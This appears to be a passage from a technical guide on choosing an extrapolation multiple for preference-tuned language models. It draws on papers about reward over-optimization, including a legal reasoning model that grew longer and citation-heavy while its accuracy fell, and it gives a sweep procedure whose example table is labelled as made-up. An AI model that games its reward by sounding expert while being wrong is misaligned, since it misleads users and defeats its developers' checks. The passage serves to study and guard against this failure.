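The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods degrade at higher KL divergence much as methods with a separate reward model do, as their implicit reward moves away from what people want. Extrapolating past a DPO checkpoint follows the same implicit reward.

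#### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe divergence depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. If the tuned model is K nats from the start checkpoint, its average gain in true reward is at most

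σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits on the gain. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, a model that moves K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K). The data sets the second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and if rewards are normally distributed, the best of these is only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. Once K exceeds log(2pM), moving further can't add real quality, although the proxy's score may keep rising.

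The useful divergence grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so ten times as many add about 2.3 nats. If every answer suited every prompt (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the second ceiling by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, used the proxy to pick the best of N, and recorded the highest gold reward over all values of N. The square root of log M fitted this peak with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish the two. The results therefore support the claim that more data helps slowly more strongly than they support the exact formula.

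Reweighting the sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy reward gave similar results. This is the exact, whole-answer version of extrapolating logits. Every answer came from an ordinary chat model, so over-optimization can happen without broken text.

The result gives a rough way to think about λ. If the implicit rewards of sampled answers are about normally distributed, exact extrapolation multiplies the KL divergence by λ². When the aligned checkpoint is K₁ nats from the start and the data supports K* nats, the largest useful multiple is

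λ = √(K* / K₁)

With K₁ = 2 and K* = 8, this gives λ = 2. Ten times the data would raise K* to 10.3 and λ only to about 2.3. In practice nobody knows K*, because it depends on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Developers have to find it by testing.

#### A legal model that learned to sound right

A small measured divergence does not guarantee quality either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a legal reasoning model on an imperfect reward. The table shows three early checkpoints from the 476-step run, with accuracy on 84 questions the model had not trained on.

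| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal phrases, which made them look more expert.

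Training programs often log KL as an average per token, in which case the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger than these figures. A developer who sets a limit on KL should check whether the program reports it per token or over the whole answer.

### Choosing λ automatically

*AR-MAP* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the multiple, γ, from preference pairs, without running a benchmark. The method is for diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The two models tested, SDAR 8B and Dream 7B, were developed from ordinary language models and have the same arrangement of weights. The researchers ran DPO on an ordinary model and added γ times the resulting weight change to the diffusion model.

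The best γ varied from test to test, as these results for SDAR show. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | γ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 60.4 | – | – |
| MATH-500 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | – | – |
| AlpacaEval | 31.3 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 64.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 41.1 | 52.9 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 67.2 |

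The researchers conclude that reasoning is more fragile than open-ended writing. This may be true, but the weight difference in the mathematics rows comes from training on mathematics problems, while the one in the other two rows comes from training on general preference data. The same γ may therefore be a longer step in the mathematics rows.

The automatic search works as follows:

1. Take 4,096 preference pairs from the training data.
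2. Add the weight difference with γ = 1 and compute the implicit reward of both answers in each pair.
3. Record how often the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward.
4. Raise γ by 2 and repeat until this accuracy falls.
5. Test the whole number just below the last γ, then keep whichever value had the highest accuracy.

The search found the best whole number in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, it chose 4 instead of 5 and lost less than a point.

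This search could work for weights because accuracy changes only when the network responds nonlinearly to its weights. If extrapolation simply multiplied every implicit reward by γ, the order of the two answers would never change and accuracy would be the same at every γ. A fall in accuracy is therefore a sign that the linear approximation is failing. For the same reason, the search would be much less useful for extrapolated logits. It also can't detect over-optimization, because it compares the model with the same preferences that produced the weight difference.

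Other searches need no labels. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) describes adding an SFT difference and an RLVR difference to a base model, each scaled by its own factor between 0 and 2. The search tries 100 combinations and looks for those where repeated answers to the same question agree and perplexity stays low. Agreement is only a proxy for correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

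For models that design molecules, *Look the Other Way* (2025) suggests a simpler rule of raising the multiple until the success rate starts to fall. The researchers subtracted a difference learned from unwanted molecules. The success rate rose, levelled off at multiples between 0.3 and 0.5, and then declined, but the share of chemically valid molecules fell from the beginning. Because validity can fall while the success rate is still rising, a developer should track validity separately.

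### A procedure for choosing λ

These results suggest the following way to choose λ for a preference-tuned model:

1. Test λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. If the middle score is below both of the others, don't extrapolate.
2. Sweep upwards from λ = 1 in small steps, such as 1.05, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. For a model with very little preference training, start with larger steps and refine them later.
3. At each step, generate answers to about 1,000 prompts and score them with one judge.
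4. Record the average length, the share of answers that never stop, the share with format errors, and the KL divergence from the start checkpoint.
5. Give answers to a fresh set of prompts to a second judge from a different model family, and have people read a sample.
6. Test abilities outside the aim of the training, such as mathematics, coding, long conversations and refusals of harmless requests.
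7. Choose a λ below the point where any of these measures bends sharply.

Counting unfinished answers is more sensitive than tracking average length. If a normal answer has 500 tokens and the program cuts answers off at 2,048, a model that fails to stop 5% of the time raises the average by only 77 tokens, which could be mistaken for ordinary wordiness.

The following sweep uses made-up figures to show how the measures can disagree. The second judge's win rate is measured against answers from the model at λ = 1.

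| λ | First judge's score | Second judge's win rate | Tokens | Unfinished | KL (nats) | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | – | 350 | 0.2% | 4 | 80% |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 53% | 370 | 0.2% | 5 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 55% | 395 | 0.3% | 6 | 79% |
| 1.3 | 5.6 | 54% | 440 | 0.4% | 7 | 78% |
| 1.4 | 5.7 | 50% | 520 | 1.5% | 9 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 38% | 800 | 12% | 14 | 60% |

The first judge scores λ = 1.4 highest, but the second scores it no higher than λ = 1, and the maths score has dropped by 6 points, so the first judge is probably rewarding length or style. At λ = 1.5 the text itself is breaking down, and KL divergence is 3.5 times its value at λ = 1, well above the 2.25 times (1.5²) that the idealized calculation gives.

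The best choice is 1.1 or 1.2. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the second judge's results don't reliably separate 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. When several values are this close, the smallest is usually the better choice, because quality can fall much faster past the peak than it rises before it.

The sweep takes little compute compared with training. For a 7B model, Zheng and colleagues needed about five minutes on one A100 to test each value, including scoring. The second judge and the extra benchmarks add to this time, but a developer only needs to run them on a few promising values. The developer has to repeat the sweep after any further training, because training changes the length and direction of the weight difference.
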